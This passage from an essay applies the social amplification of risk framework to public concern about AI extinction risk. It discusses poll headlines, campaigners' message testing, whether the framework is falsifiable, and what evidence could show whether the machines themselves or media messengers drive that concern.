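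Headlines about such polls also slightly amplify the concern they report. In mid-September, The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) summarized a poll in which about two-thirds of people saw a "moderate risk". Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) appeared the same day. Two days later, *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) attributed the finding to a *Politico* poll. All three seem to describe the same survey. If so, the same answers were described as seeing a "moderate risk", as "fear" and, within two days, as being "terrified".

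### Campaigns that did not mobilize the public

If campaigners had manufactured the concern, their messages should work on the public. *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, written by campaigners, argues that warnings about extinction mostly fail to do so. Its evidence predates the incidents of 2026. Concern about loss of control had stayed near 60% while the warnings multiplied. Few people searched Google for "AI extinction", even after the statement of May 2023. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed close to zero until late August 2025, when news stories linked chatbots to the suicides of young people.

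In June 2025, the campaigners asked about 2,000 people in each of five countries to name important problems, and AI ranked below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. They later tested messages by showing people four at a time and asking which were most and least likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition. Extinction ranked last overall. According to the paper's summary, it ranked last in every group, but the paper's own breakdown places it fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

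The campaigners wanted to change their colleagues' strategy, so they had a reason to emphasize its failure. The test measured willingness to act, but people can believe a warning without signing anything. The campaigners also acknowledge that search figures are an imperfect guide and that nobody has tested their psychological explanations on messages about AI.

Their findings still count against the idea that a campaign stirred up public concern. The campaigns of 2014 to 2023 seem to have had more effect on officials, journalists and donors than on voters, who responded more to news of particular deaths. That pattern fits the 1988 paper's emphasis on events, but it fits the correction reading poorly, because one might expect people who had finally heard a sound argument that they faced extinction to act on it.

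### Whether the framework could turn out to be wrong

Moussaïd and colleagues wrote in 2015 that researchers widely assumed the framework's overall perspective but that it had "undergone limited empirical analysis". Its originators subtitled their 1988 paper "A Conceptual Framework" and did not promise a theory. A framework can help researchers decide where to look even if it predicts nothing.

Parts of the framework are testable, however. Burns and colleagues could have found that news coverage made no difference to the impact of their 108 hazard events, and the chain experiments could have shown that people passed on a warning unchanged. Either result would have counted against the framework, but neither occurred.

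The charge is harder to answer for the history of takeover risk as a whole. The *New York Times* turned Wiener away in 1949, and in 2009 it ran the Asilomar panel's reassurances under a headline about scientists' worries. The framework describes the first as attenuation and the second as amplification, but it gives no rule that would have predicted either. Bareis and colleagues make a related complaint about the warnings themselves, that nobody can prove or disprove such futures, only judge how plausible they are. Together these complaints mean that a researcher can reinterpret both the size of the danger and the behaviour of the messengers to suit any outcome.

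The chain experiments suggest a way to answer critics who say the social amplification framework only redescribes events. If the direction in which a message changes depends on what people already believed, researchers who measure those beliefs can predict the direction before anyone passes the message on. Researchers could also take real past warnings, with the dates and outcomes removed, and use the framework to identify which ones the press amplified. If they did no better than people who had never heard of the framework, the critics would be right.

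### What would separate the readings

The most useful evidence would come from countries where people use similar AI systems but hear about them from different messengers. Concern should be similar across those countries if the machines drive it, and should vary with the coverage if the messengers do. China is an obvious candidate, since its people use capable chatbots and its government has far more control over the press. But coverage and use are hard to separate. Italy blocked ChatGPT for about four weeks in the spring of 2023, which might have made a natural experiment, but the block was itself news about a risk, so it affected coverage as well as use.

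If advances in the machines explain the rise in concern, specialists' views should have moved first, because specialists see what the machines can do before most journalists. Selman's account of his colleagues' opinions supports this, but he gave it from memory. In AI Impacts' surveys, the median chance that respondents gave to an extremely bad outcome did not change, although coverage of AI soared after the release of ChatGPT.

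That doesn't show that the machines changed nothing, because the question was about the effects of machines that can already do everything better than people. Progress towards such machines should change when researchers expect them to arrive, but not necessarily how dangerous researchers think they would be. The expected date did move, from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 in the 2023 survey. ChatGPT appeared between the two surveys, so they cannot show whether the researchers responded to the machines or to the publicity.

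Pollsters could also ask worried people for their reasons. Someone persuaded by the argument about goals would mention it, as the correction reading predicts. Someone impressed by the machines would describe what she had seen one do, and someone alarmed by a campaign might name Hawking or Hinton. People are poor judges of why they hold their opinions, so the answers would be more useful for comparing countries or years than for estimating how often each cause was responsible.

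The July attack on Hugging Face suddenly changed the evidence about machines, but it did not show whether machines or messengers explain the rise in concern, because everyone learned of it from the messengers. Quinnipiac's one comparison with a poll from before the attack also showed little change.
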